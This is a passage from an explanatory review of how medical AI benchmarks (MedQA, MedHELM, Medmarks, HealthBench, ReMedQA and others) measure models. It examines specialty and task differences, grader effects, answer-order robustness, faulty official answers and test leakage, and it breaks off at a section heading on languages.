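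Earlier analyses found different numbers of factors. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a study of 29 models identified three separable factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. A later study found a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variance, and a second factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge.

These studies cover skills such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge, but don't separate medical specialties such as cardiology and neurology. Two branches of medicine are presumably more alike than those skills, so the general factor within medicine may be even stronger. But the samples mix weak and strong models, which inflates a general factor just as it inflates reliability. Among a few leading models, the differences that the general factor doesn't explain could matter relatively more.

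*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to medicine. It analyses each subject in the MMLU exam collection separately, using the probability that each model gave to the right answer. The main dimension was 4.8 times as large as the next one in anatomy, 6.1 times in clinical knowledge and 7.1 times in college medicine, but only 1.7 times in abstract algebra. The questions in each medical subject therefore mostly measure one thing, though we can't tell from this whether it is the same thing in every subject.

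*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on specialties. It tested 38 models on 2,756 real cases from online medical communities. The models write free-text advice, and an AI grader checks it against points from doctors' replies. Models' scores in cardiology, infectious disease, haematology and lung medicine correlated above 0.9 with one another. Scores in pathology and radiation oncology correlated less strongly with those in other fields.

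These correlations are not corrected for measurement error, so the true correlations among the big medical specialties must be higher still, and probably too high for separate scores to add much. The low correlations are harder to interpret. The benchmark covers 38 specialties with an average of 73 cases each, and niche fields have fewer. If pathology scores had a reliability of 0.4 and cardiology scores 0.9, two perfectly correlated abilities would show a correlation of only 0.6 (the square root of 0.4 × 0.9). Pathology may be a distinct skill for AI models, or its scores may just be based on too few cases.

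The researchers also found that models did consistently better in gastroenterology and emergency medicine than in dentistry, paediatric surgery and allergy. They suggest that models have less training data in the fields where they scored lower. The cases in those fields may also be harder, or the grading criteria stricter. Low dentistry scores across all models are a useful warning to dentists, but don't help them choose a model.

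### Training on one specialty

If specialties were largely separate bodies of knowledge, a model trained on cardiology questions should improve most in cardiology. Yan and colleagues, who built the specialty-labelled collection S-MedQA, tested this by training a separate copy of Mistral-Instruct v0.2, a small open model, on each of six specialties. They then ran every copy on all six test sets, shuffling the answer options five times per question so that a preference for, say, option A would not distort the result.

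The copy trained on a specialty never did best on that specialty. On cardiology, for example, the cardiology copy scored 51.8% and the infectious disease copy scored 55.4%. Yan and colleagues also ran the experiment on seven other models, including the previous version of Mistral, which showed a quite different pattern.

| Test set | Questions | v0.2, own specialty | v0.2, best other specialty | v0.1, own specialty | v0.1, best other specialty |
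|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | 80 | 51.8% | 55.4% | 52.8% | 51.5% |
| Gastroenterology | 83 | 54.1% | 54.8% | 50.4% | 46.3% |
| Infectious diseases | 102 | 43.0% | 45.7% | 49.0% | 47.7% |
| Neurology | 74 | 45.7% | 47.8% | 44.0% | 44.3% |
| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 88 | 51.5% | 56.0% | 53.8% | 51.0% |
| Paediatrics | 90 | 46.1% | 49.0% | 48.9% | 48.9% |

For v0.2, the largest gap between a specialty's own copy and the best other copy is 4.5 points, or about four questions. Each copy is also at a disadvantage because it is compared with the best of five others. If all six were equally good at everything, each would have a one-in-six chance of coming first on its own specialty, and about a third of the time none of them would.

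For v0.1, the specialty's own copy came first in four of the six specialties and tied in a fifth. If all the copies were equally good, the specialty's own copy would come first in four or more less than 1% of the time, although one such result among eight models is less surprising.

Averaging scores over all six test sets uses more of the data than counting winners. The copies of Mistral v0.2 averaged 48.7% on their own specialties and 48.6% on the others, while the v0.1 copies averaged 49.8% and 45.5%. Specialty training therefore appears to have given the v0.1 copies an advantage of about four points in their own specialties and the v0.2 copies none.

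Yan and colleagues argue that the training mostly moved the models toward general medical language and added little specialty knowledge. As evidence, they show that training v0.2 on any one specialty made it more likely to produce medical terms from all six. This is a reasonable explanation for v0.2, but the gains were modest. The untrained model averaged 46.9% and the trained copies between 46.5% and 50.8%, and every copy scored below the untrained model's 48.2% on infectious diseases. The v0.1 results suggest that specialty knowledge can matter.

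### How many questions would be enough?

The best models make only about 44 errors on MedQA's 1,273 test questions, which leaves much less data for comparing specialties. If those errors fell at random across 11 topics of about 116 questions each, the average topic would have four errors, but the worst would typically have about seven and the best about one. The models would then score roughly 94% on the worst topic and 99% on the best, a five-point gap due entirely to chance. With S-MedQA's 15 specialties, the average would be only about three errors, even if every question had a specialty label.

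To detect a real difference between two specialties, a test needs enough questions in each. For the usual standard, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the approximate number per specialty is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the model's true accuracies in the two specialties.

| True accuracies | Questions per specialty | Total for 15 specialties |
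|---|---|---|
| 95% and 90% | about 430 | about 6,500 |
| 90% and 85% | about 680 | about 10,200 |
| 75% and 70% | about 1,250 | about 18,700 |

These numbers are for one comparison chosen in advance. Fifteen specialties make 105 possible pairs, and a strict correction for testing all of them multiplies the number of questions needed by about 2.4. Even to distinguish 95% accuracy from 90%, the fifteen specialties together would then need about 15,500 questions, more than the 12,723 in the whole American part of MedQA, including its training questions.

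Comparing two models on one specialty takes fewer questions, because both can answer the same ones. If exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of the questions, about 310 questions are enough to detect a five-point difference. MEDIRT's full pool of 7,906 questions has at least that many in every topic except communication and biostatistics, and biostatistics falls just short.

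## Does performance depend on the kind of clinical task?

Writing up a clinic visit, calculating a risk score and choosing a billing code differ from each other more than answering a question about the heart differs from answering one about the brain. A model could therefore do one of these tasks well and another badly without any gap in its medical knowledge. MedHELM, a suite of benchmarks built mainly at Stanford University, directly tests whether performance varies by task. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) released it as a preprint, and the journal version is *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2026).

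### What MedHELM measures

The researchers drafted a list of 98 tasks that AI might do in healthcare and showed it to 29 clinicians from 14 specialties. The clinicians rated its coverage 4.21 out of 5 and suggested additions. The final list has 121 tasks in 22 subcategories and five categories. Since 26 of the 29 clinicians worked at Stanford, the list probably describes the work of a large American teaching hospital better than that of a rural clinic.

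The team then looked for a benchmark for every subcategory and built new ones where none existed. The preprint has 35 benchmarks and the journal version has 37. In one, the model reads a note about a patient in intensive care and calculates a score for organ failure. In another, it turns a recorded conversation into a clinic note, and in a third it decides whether a patient is eligible for hospice care. Fourteen of the datasets are private, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training, but outsiders can't check them.

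The nine models tested are all from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are out of date. The table gives the range of their scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Category | Preprint, 2025 | Journal version, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | 0.76–0.89 | 0.76–0.89 |
| Clinical note generation | 0.74–0.85 | 0.74–0.85 |
| Medical research assistance | 0.65–0.75 | 0.65–0.75 |
| Clinical decision support | 0.61–0.76 | 0.63–0.77 |
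| Administration and workflow | 0.53–0.63 | 0.53–0.63 |

Only decision support changed between the versions, and it was the only category to gain benchmarks. Adding two exams, MedQA and MedMCQA, to the ten existing tests made AI look slightly better at helping doctors decide.

### Two winners

In the preprint, DeepSeek R1 won 66% of its head-to-head comparisons and OpenAI's o3-mini won 64%, but o3-mini had the higher average score (0.77 against 0.75). A model wins a comparison when its score on a benchmark is at least as high as its rival's, however small the lead, whereas the average reflects the size of each lead.

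The benchmark scores in the journal version show why the two summaries differed. R1 was ahead of o3-mini on 19 benchmarks, behind on 14 and level on four. R1's leads averaged less than 0.04 on the 0–1 scale, while o3-mini's averaged 0.10. In this version the two models tie with a 66% win rate, probably because o3-mini came first on both of the added exams.

More than half of o3-mini's lead over R1 in average score comes from one benchmark, EHRSHOT, in which models use the codes in a patient's record to predict whether some event will happen to the patient. o3-mini scored 0.64 and R1 only 0.22. But GPT-4o mini, which won just 37% of its comparisons overall, scored 0.91, and a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B, scored 0.81. This is probably because most of the events never happen, so a model that nearly always answers "no" gets a high score even if it is poor at prediction.

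### Why 0.85 for notes and 0.61 for administration are not comparable

Bedi and colleagues (2026) conclude that models do best at notes and patient communication and worst at administration. They suggest that administrative work may use data that models did not see in training. That may be right, but the categories also use different kinds of score. The table shows six of the benchmarks. The last column, from Bedi and colleagues (2025), gives the smallest difference between two models that each benchmark would detect 80% of the time.

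| Task | How the benchmark scores it | Blind guessing | Range, nine models | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical calculation | Right number, sometimes with a tolerance | About 0 | 0.11–0.35 | 0.037 |
| Database queries | Query returns the right result | About 0 | 0.07–0.32 | 0.034 |
| Billing codes | F1 | About 0 | 0.19–0.35 | 0.015 |
| Ear, nose and throat referral | Exact match, three options | About 0.33 | 0.36–0.61 | 0.045 |
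| Hospice referral | Exact match, two options | About 0.50 | 0.60–0.78 | 0.042 |
| Clinic notes | Ratings from three AI graders | Not applicable | 0.78–0.92 | 0.012 |

F1 combines the share of the model's codes that are correct with the share of the correct codes that it found. A score of 0.35 on billing codes is more impressive than 0.60 on hospice referrals, because guessing could hardly reach the first, while a coin flip would nearly reach the second.

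Three AI graders (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) each rate every free-text answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the score is the mean of the nine ratings. Clarity ratings were close to the maximum, averaging about 4.9, against 4.2 for accuracy and 3.7 for completeness. When the ratings are rescaled so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1, the average free-text score is about 0.81. Leaving out clarity would lower it to 0.73, roughly level with research assistance and decision support.

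The graders' ratings are also uncertain. The researchers compared them with clinicians' ratings on 56 answers and found an agreement of 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect, slightly above the 0.43 between clinicians. The 95% interval for the graders' agreement is 0.10 to 0.69. On clinic notes alone, the graders' agreement with clinicians was 0.31, lower than the 0.45 for ROUGE-L, a crude measure of how many words an answer shares with a reference text. All three graders were also among the models being tested, but this can't explain why R1, which was not a grader, tied for first place in notes.

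The category names can also mislead. Fifteen of the 22 subcategories contain only one benchmark each. The only benchmark under "scheduling resources and staff" is the hospice test, which involves no scheduling. A hospital that wants help with staff rotas or letters to insurers learns almost nothing from the administration score. Three of the eight benchmarks under patient communication test text classification, such as identifying whether a parent or other proxy wrote a message from a patient's account.

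### Same MedQA score, different work

Comparing models within a task is safer because they all answer the same questions and are scored the same way. Five of the nine models scored between 0.85 and 0.88 on MedHELM's 1,000 MedQA questions, a range too narrow to rank most of them.

| Model | MedQA | Share of comparisons won | Medical calculation | Database queries | Billing codes | Clinic notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
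| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 58% | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.86 | 66% | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.86 | 63% | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.86 | 63% | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 | 43% | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.90 |

R1 beats GPT-4o by 16 points on calculation and loses to it by 24 points on database queries. Both gaps are several times the detectable difference, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Across all nine models, scores on the two tasks correlate at only about 0.2. Nine models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but this is far below the correlations above 0.9 that Yan, Ji and colleagues found between the big medical specialties. Splitting scores by task seems to reveal more than splitting them by specialty.

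However, a real difference in scores may not reflect a difference in ability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one of the best programming models of its day, so its score of 0.08 on database queries more likely comes from a mismatch with the test's requirements than from an inability to write queries. A hospital would want to look at the failed queries before ruling the model out.

Models with higher MedQA scores still tend to win more comparisons overall, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. The three models with the lowest MedQA scores, between 0.75 and 0.80, also won the fewest comparisons. But MedQA scores are little help in choosing among several strong models for a given job.

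MedHELM overstates some of the differences between models. The journal version describes the gaps as statistically meaningful in general. But on CDI-QA, which asks whether a condition was present when the patient was admitted, eight of the nine models scored between 0.56 and 0.60. The gaps between those eight are below the smallest detectable difference, 0.05, but the win rate still counts every pair as a win or a loss.

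The paper also reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash fell 42 percentile points between LM Arena, a general ranking based on users' votes, and MedHELM. But it ranked 31st of 224 models in LM Arena and sixth of nine in MedHELM, where all nine were strong. Among the six models that the paper places in both rankings, Gemini 2.0 Flash dropped from fourth to sixth, and o3-mini rose from fifth to second. So medical tasks seem to change the order, but much less than the percentiles suggest.

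Newer models have since joined the public leaderboard. On February 5, 2026, GPT-5 led with a win rate of 0.703, followed by o4-mini with 0.697, according to Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2026). These figures aren't comparable with R1's 0.66, because a win rate depends on which other models are included. Adding strong models lowers a model's win rate even if its answers stay the same.

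Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM MedQA* lists MedQA as saturated in version 4.0.0 of the suite, which covers 13 models. The lab's *MedHELM Medbullets* lists Medbullets as unsaturated, although that benchmark also consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American licensing exam. So the exam format does not cause saturation. But Medbullets has only about 300 questions and a detectable difference of 0.079, so although better models could still score higher on it, it cannot distinguish between models with close scores.

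### Medmarks: fixed answers against free text

*Medmarks*, published in May 2026, covers newer models and many more of them, with 61 models tested in 71 configurations. Its 30 benchmarks are all public and are split into two parts. One part has tasks with answers that a script can check, such as multiple-choice questions and calculations. The other has open-ended tasks, such as advising patients and writing notes, and AI graders score the responses.

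Medmarks also ranks by win rate, with a tie worth half a win. It gives larger benchmarks more weight, but only in proportion to the logarithm of their size:

overall win rate = Σ [log(N) × win rate on the benchmark] / Σ log(N)

where N is the number of questions in each benchmark. The Spanish exam collection HEAD-QA v2, with 12,800 questions, therefore counts about twice as much as M-ARC, which has 100. Without the logarithm it would count 128 times as much.

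Twelve models took both parts. The table shows the eight that did best on the checkable part, with ranks among the twelve.

| Model | Checkable answers | Rank | Open-ended answers | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.663 | 1 | 0.471 | 8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.640 | 2 | 0.624 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.626 | 3 | 0.500 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.624 | 4 | 0.639 | 1 |
| GLM 4.7 | 0.620 | 5 | 0.452 | 9 |
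| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.603 | 6 | 0.516 | 5 |
| Baichuan M3 | 0.598 | 7 | 0.568 | 3 |
| gpt-oss 120b (high) | 0.587 | 8 | 0.551 | 4 |

The win rates in the two columns are calculated against different sets of models, so only the ranks are comparable. Across all twelve models, the two rankings correlate at about 0.55. Gemini 3 Pro's fall is the most striking. Medmarks ranks it six places below GPT-5.1 on open-ended tasks, while in the Vals AI table for MedQA, the slightly later Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview differs from GPT-5.1 by 0.01 percentage points.

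GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, graded nearly all of the open-ended benchmarks, usually together with a model from Google or xAI. None of the four OpenAI models ranks lower on the open-ended part than on the checkable part, and three rank higher. This could be because the grader favoured models from its own company, or because OpenAI trained its models harder on this kind of answer. Favouritism can't easily explain why the two Baichuan models, which are built for medicine and come from a different company, also rose by three and four places.

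Medmarks also shows how much a task score can depend on test conditions. Models had no calculator in its standard run of MedCalc-Bench, the calculation benchmark also used in MedHELM, but many could use a calculator or write code in a second run. Some improved a lot and others got worse. GLM 4.7 got 219 questions wrong that it had answered correctly without tools, and in nearly half of those cases the software could not find an answer in the required format. Gemini 3 Pro received the correct result from its tool but submitted a different answer 13 times. A hospital would presumably connect its model to a calculator, so errors like these matter more to it than a low score in unaided arithmetic.

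### HealthBench: marking a conversation

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, is one of the open-ended tests in Medmarks and the best-known alternative to exam questions. It contains 5,000 health conversations with patients or professionals. The model writes the next reply, and an AI grader checks it against criteria that doctors wrote for that conversation. In total, 262 doctors who had practised in 60 countries wrote 48,562 different criteria.

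Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A reply's score is

points for all criteria it meets, including negative ones / total of the positive points available

Suppose a user describes chest pain. The criteria might give 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 6 for asking about breathlessness and 4 for using plain language, and subtract 8 for recommending a drug that could do harm. A reply that tells the user in plain language to call an ambulance, but also recommends the drug, gets 10 + 4 − 8 = 6 of the 20 possible points, or 30%.

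The conversations fall into seven themes:

| Theme | Conversations | What a good reply does |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | 1,097 | Fits local diseases and resources |
| Responding under uncertainty | 1,071 | Shows doubt where the evidence is unclear |
| Expertise-tailored communication | 919 | Suits a doctor or a layperson |
| Context seeking | 594 | Asks for missing information that matters |
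| Emergency referrals | 482 | Sends people to urgent care when they need it |
| Health data tasks | 477 | Handles records and notes correctly |
| Response depth | 360 | Gives the right amount of detail |

The criteria are also grouped into five axes: completeness (39% of them), accuracy (33%), context awareness (16%), communication quality (8%) and following instructions (4%). Scores can therefore be broken down by what was right or wrong in the reply, as well as by the kind of situation, which is what the themes cover. Models tended to do better on emergency referrals than on context seeking. However, comparing themes has the same weakness as comparing MedHELM's categories, because the doctors may have written harder criteria for one theme than for another.

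At release, GPT-4o scored 32% and o3 scored 60%, so the benchmark was far from saturated. It also separates models that do similarly well on exams. The 2026 *Nature Medicine* study that ranked general-purpose models above OpenEvidence used both kinds of question, and also tested UpToDate's AI tool for doctors. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini led on licensing-exam questions with 97.4%, but on open-ended conversations GPT scored 88.0%, Gemini 79.3% and Claude 77.0%. OpenEvidence scored 89.6% on the exam questions and 62.6% on the conversations, while UpToDate scored 88.4% and 61.3%. The gap between the general models and these two tools was much wider in conversation than on the exam.

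This is the same reversal between Gemini and GPT as in Medmarks, but it is not fully independent evidence, because the *Nature Medicine* study took its conversations from HealthBench, which is also part of Medmarks. OpenAI chose which behaviour HealthBench rewards and presumably values the same behaviour when it trains its models. GPT's lead may well carry over to other medical conversations, but a test designed by someone else would show this more convincingly.

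Bedi and colleagues (2026) object instead that HealthBench rewards exhaustive, cautious replies. Such replies suit a patient consulting a chatbot alone at home, but a doctor between appointments may want two lines and would ask a follow-up question if they were not enough. Because completeness makes up the largest share of the criteria, a model can also raise its score by writing more.

HealthBench Professional, a 2026 version for professional use, adjusts scores for the length of replies. LLM Reference, a website that tracks benchmark results, listed GPT-5.6 Sol first in July 2026 with an adjusted score of 60.5. GPT-5.6 Terra, whose replies averaged 3,618 characters, was second despite a raw score of 62.4. The adjustment must have lowered Terra's score by at least 1.9 points. A comparison that mixed raw and adjusted scores could put the two models in the wrong order.

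Differences in grading also make scores hard to compare between companies. LLM Reference warns that OpenAI's official scores are not comparable with the HealthBench results Anthropic publishes for its own models. Medmarks results are on another scale, because Medmarks replaced the original grader, GPT-4.1, which was slow and expensive, with GPT-5 mini. The 88.0% in the *Nature Medicine* study is so far above o3's 60% that the researchers probably used an easier selection of criteria or a different way of scoring. A buyer choosing between a GPT model and a Claude model would need results from both on the same conversations, with the same grader and rule about length.

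## Does a high score survive when the questions are altered or checked?

A MedQA score usually comes from asking each question once, in one wording and with the options in one order. It shows how many answers were right, but not whether the model would give the same answers if asked again or if the options were reordered. Suppose a model scores 90% on each of seven versions of a test. If it misses the same questions every time, it gets 90% of the questions right in all seven versions. If its errors are independent across versions, it gets only about 48% (0.9⁷) right in all seven.

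Some models answer the same question differently when asked it again. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions ten times. On a general-knowledge exam, two small models scored 46.5% and 46.2% at the same randomness setting. The first gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on 34% of the questions, and the second on 11%. Three larger models did so on 87% to 99% of the questions, so this inconsistency seems to affect mainly small models.

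### Seven versions of each question

Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, tested 11 models on altered questions. They used 1,259 questions from MedQA, 1,000 from MedMCQA and 895 from the medical parts of MMLU, and asked each in seven versions:

1. the original
2. the right option always in position D
3. options without letters
4. options with Roman numerals
5. an instruction to pick the three wrong options
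6. "None of the provided options" in place of the right option
7. no options, so that the model writes its own answer

For the last version, one language model matched each written answer to an option, and another judged the answers that matched none. The researchers then calculated two measures:

ReAcc = questions answered correctly in all seven versions / all questions

ReCon = questions answered the same way in all seven versions, right or wrong / all questions

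The table shows the MedQA results. The last column recalculates ReAcc without the "none" version.

| Model | Original accuracy | "None" version | ReCon | ReAcc | ReAcc without "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 94.4% | 72.4% | 68.2% | 65.9% | 81.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 91.8% | 73.0% | 67.6% | 62.4% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.4% | 58.1% | 50.7% | 47.6% | 71.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 85.8% | 61.9% | 54.0% | 49.4% | 66.2% |
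| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.1% | 41.7% | 37.9% | 34.0% | 61.0% |
| MedGemma 4B | 65.7% | 4.7% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 26.5% |
| Llama3-Med42-8B | 62.9% | 26.9% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.4% | 24.1% | 11.9% | 6.1% | 15.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 60.4% | 32.4% | 15.4% | 12.3% | 25.0% |
| MediPhi 3.8B | 57.1% | 22.4% | 13.4% | 8.6% | 25.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 52.5% | 11.1% | 6.2% | 3.3% | 16.8% |

GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash differ by three points on the original questions and by 18 points in ReAcc, so measuring consistency can distinguish models with similar accuracy. But ReAcc can't be higher than the lowest of the seven accuracies, and every model's accuracy is lowest on the "none" version. That alteration accounts for more than half of GPT-5-mini's drop from 94.4% on the original questions to 65.9% in ReAcc.

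Leaving out the version in which "none" is the correct answer also changes one of the paper's conclusions. Cocchieri and colleagues say that medical training does not make models more robust. MedGemma 4B, a medical model, has the lowest ReAcc of all because it almost never picks "none". Without that version, it has the highest ReAcc of the six small models, and all three medical models beat the general models they came from. The researchers note this reversal in an appendix and suggest that medical training may teach a model to assume that one of the options must be right.

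Some of the remaining inconsistency probably has little to do with medicine. On MedMCQA, labeling the answer options with Roman numerals lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 82.5% to 67.8%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed. Replacing A with I can't make a question medically harder, so the drop more likely comes from how GPT-5-mini writes numerals or how the scoring software reads them. The researchers also allowed GPT-5-mini and Gemini little reasoning and ran each version only once, so they couldn't measure how often answers would have varied across seven identical runs.

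*Medmarks* tests whether the order of the answer options affects scores. On the 100 questions of M-ARC, Grok 4's best and worst scores differed by 11 points when the options were reordered between runs and by 2 points when they stayed in place. The gaps were 5 and 3 points for GPT-5.1, and 5 and 2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Order clearly affected Grok 4, but for the other two models the extra variation was two or three questions.

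Small models can depend much more on the order of the answer options. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) reordered the options in MedMCQA, and MedGemma 4B changed its answer 59.1% of the time. In one example it chose B both times, although B was now a different answer. When the researchers skipped the written answer and took the letter the model rated most probable, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 51.8% and the preference for certain positions almost disappeared. Some of the model's errors therefore came from producing the written answer, not from gaps in its knowledge.

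Irrelevant details about the patient can also change answers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added a sentence giving the patient's race and sex to 150 MedQA questions. Across six small and mid-sized models, 20.3% of the answers changed. That figure probably overstates the effect of race and sex. The added sentence also gave the patient's age as 45 whenever the software found no age at the start of the case, even if the patient was a newborn. The researchers also compared each answer with a single baseline answer, so the figure includes ordinary variation between runs.

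### When the right answer is missing

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had earlier tested the "none" alteration alone in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They replaced the right option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers", and a clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice in 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of those 68 questions.

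| Model | Correct, original | Correct, altered | Drop | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 | 57 of 68 | 6 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 11 | 16.2 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 42 | 18 | 26.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63 | 40 | 23 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58 | 33 | 25 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 26 | 38.2 |

The model names in the middle three rows are uncertain because the paper's text and table disagree. The rows follow the text, and Scimex's press summary, *AI may be good at parroting medical answers*, also gives a drop of 18 for ChatGPT. The table lists drops of 18 for Claude, 23 for Gemini and 25 for GPT-4o.

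Bedi, Jiang and colleagues argue that both versions require the same clinical reasoning, so a model that reasons should do equally well on both. They think the drops suggest that models answer partly by matching familiar patterns of question and answer.

One objection is that the altered questions are harder, because a model has to be confident that three of the four options are wrong instead of only finding the best one. Many MedQA questions ask for the "most appropriate" next step, and once the best step is removed, the second best may be a reasonable choice. The clinician's check supports this objection, because 32 of the 100 altered questions were left out of the test.

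This is a bigger problem for ReMedQA, which applied the alteration to all 1,259 MedQA questions it used and reports no such check. If "none" is the right answer to only about 68% of these questions, GPT-5-mini's 72.4% and gpt-oss-120b's 73.0% may be about as high as a sensible test taker could score. Neither study tested doctors on the altered questions, which would have shown how much harder they are for people.

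The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost far fewer questions than the other four, which fits the idea that working through the options one by one protects against the alteration. DeepSeek-R1's drop of six questions is barely distinguishable from chance, because it is significant on an exact test only if the model gained none in return. But extra reasoning doesn't always help. In *Medmarks*, the gpt-oss models improved on all but two benchmarks when they reasoned for longer, and one of the exceptions was a "none of the above" test. All of these models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the size of the drops is weak evidence about current leaders.

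### Faulty questions and wrong official answers

A model can also lose marks because the question is bad. Physicians who reviewed items for *Medmarks* found several in PubMedQA that made no sense, including "Do a critical analysis of secondary overtriage to a Level I trauma center?" In an item from another benchmark, the candidate must choose between surgical drainage and antibiotics for a diabetic patient with a large infected swelling near the anus, though the reviewer noted that the patient needs both. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) gives an example from the MedExQA benchmark in which the official answer is plainly wrong, naming the ninth cranial nerve as the one for chewing instead of the fifth.

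*Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), Google's paper on a medical version of its Gemini models called Med-Gemini, reports the fullest check of MedQA. At least three US physicians answered each of the 1,273 test questions and judged its official answer. The researchers repeatedly drew committees of three from these physicians and counted a fault only when all three agreed. On average, 3.8% of the questions (about 48) lacked necessary information such as a figure, 2.9% (about 37) probably had a wrong official answer, and 0.7% (about 9) had more than one right answer.

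If 37 official answers are wrong, a model that gave the medically correct answer to every question would score 97.1%. More generally,

score = (1 − e) × a + e × m

where e is the share of wrong official answers, a is the model's accuracy on the sound questions, and m is how often it gives the official answer when that answer is wrong. With e at 2.9%, a score of 96.5% could mean 99.4% accuracy on the sound questions (if m is 0) or 96.4% (if m is 1). The better doctor can even come second. A model with 99.4% accuracy on sound questions that never repeats a wrong official answer scores 96.5%, while one with 97% accuracy that always repeats them scores 97.1%. Leading models are often two or three questions apart on MedQA, far fewer than the 37 in dispute.

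Med-Gemini's results show, though, that the 97.1% is not a firm limit. Removing the questions with missing information or wrong official answers raised its score only from 91.1% to 91.8%. If the two groups don't overlap, this removed about 85 questions, and Med-Gemini had got roughly 16 of them wrong by the official answers. If it had given the medically correct answer to all 37 questions with wrong official answers, it would have been marked wrong on all 37. So on 20 or more of them, it must have chosen the official answer, which the physicians rejected. Perhaps it learned the study sites' mistakes from MedQA's training questions, or perhaps the physicians, who worked in primary care, were wrong about some specialist questions.

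When a doctor disagrees with an official answer, it is generally hard to know why. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), two practising clinicians answered 319 MedQA questions, most of which GPT-4 had got wrong. When both disagreed with the official answer, the researchers could not tell whether the answer was wrong, the question was very hard, or the clinicians were following British practice on an American exam.

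Freyer and colleagues' rescoring suggests that missing images barely lower the best models' scores, although a model that had to guess on the 48 incomplete questions would lose about 36 marks. The text of many of these questions probably contains enough clues to answer them. Purkayastha and colleagues quote one MedQA question that refers to a missing summary but still includes the numbers needed to answer it. Alternatively, the models may have seen the questions before.

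### Questions that models may have seen

Leakage means that test questions, or close copies, were in a model's training data. It is very plausible for MedQA, whose questions have long been free to read online. If a model has memorised a share k of the questions,

score = k + (1 − k) × accuracy on unseen questions

A model with a true accuracy of 90% would score 95% if it had memorised the answers to half the questions. Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for indirect signs of memorisation.

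Cocchieri and colleagues hid the questions and showed models only the four answer options. They told each model that it had trained on the dataset and should recall the answer or guess. On MedQA, GPT-5-mini got 44.1% right, gpt-oss-120b 39.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 38.8%, while random guessing would give 25%.

Answer options can reveal a question's topic, so these scores don't measure memorisation. In one item, an option described spinal fluid with raised protein and a normal cell count. GPT-5-mini identified this as typical of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, and correctly chose it. That takes medical knowledge and some familiarity with exams, but no memory of the question. On a MedMCQA item about how quickly a gel called alginate sets, the model answered as if the question were about a muscle relaxant and picked the right number of minutes by chance.

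Questions with wrong official answers might better test whether a model has learned its answers from the benchmark. If a model repeatedly gives a wrong official answer that almost no doctor would choose, it probably learned that answer somewhere, though the source could be a textbook or study site with the same mistake.

*MedXpertQA* (2025) reports that o1 scored 96.0% on MedQA but 44.7% on MedXpertQA's text questions. The gap doesn't prove that MedQA questions leaked into o1's training data, because MedXpertQA's questions are meant to be harder and have about ten options each.

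The most direct remedy is to keep writing new questions. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026) introduce MedEvalArena, a benchmark that researchers can regenerate, and use it to compare six frontier models. But new questions can introduce new faults. Experts who reviewed the rewritten text questions for *MedXpertQA* had to correct unsuitable options in 399 of them. For *MExAS* (2026), researchers also had to clean up older material. They reused 531 short clinical texts made from MedQA questions and had to discard 48 that referred to a missing figure.

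## Can medical scores in different languages be compared?

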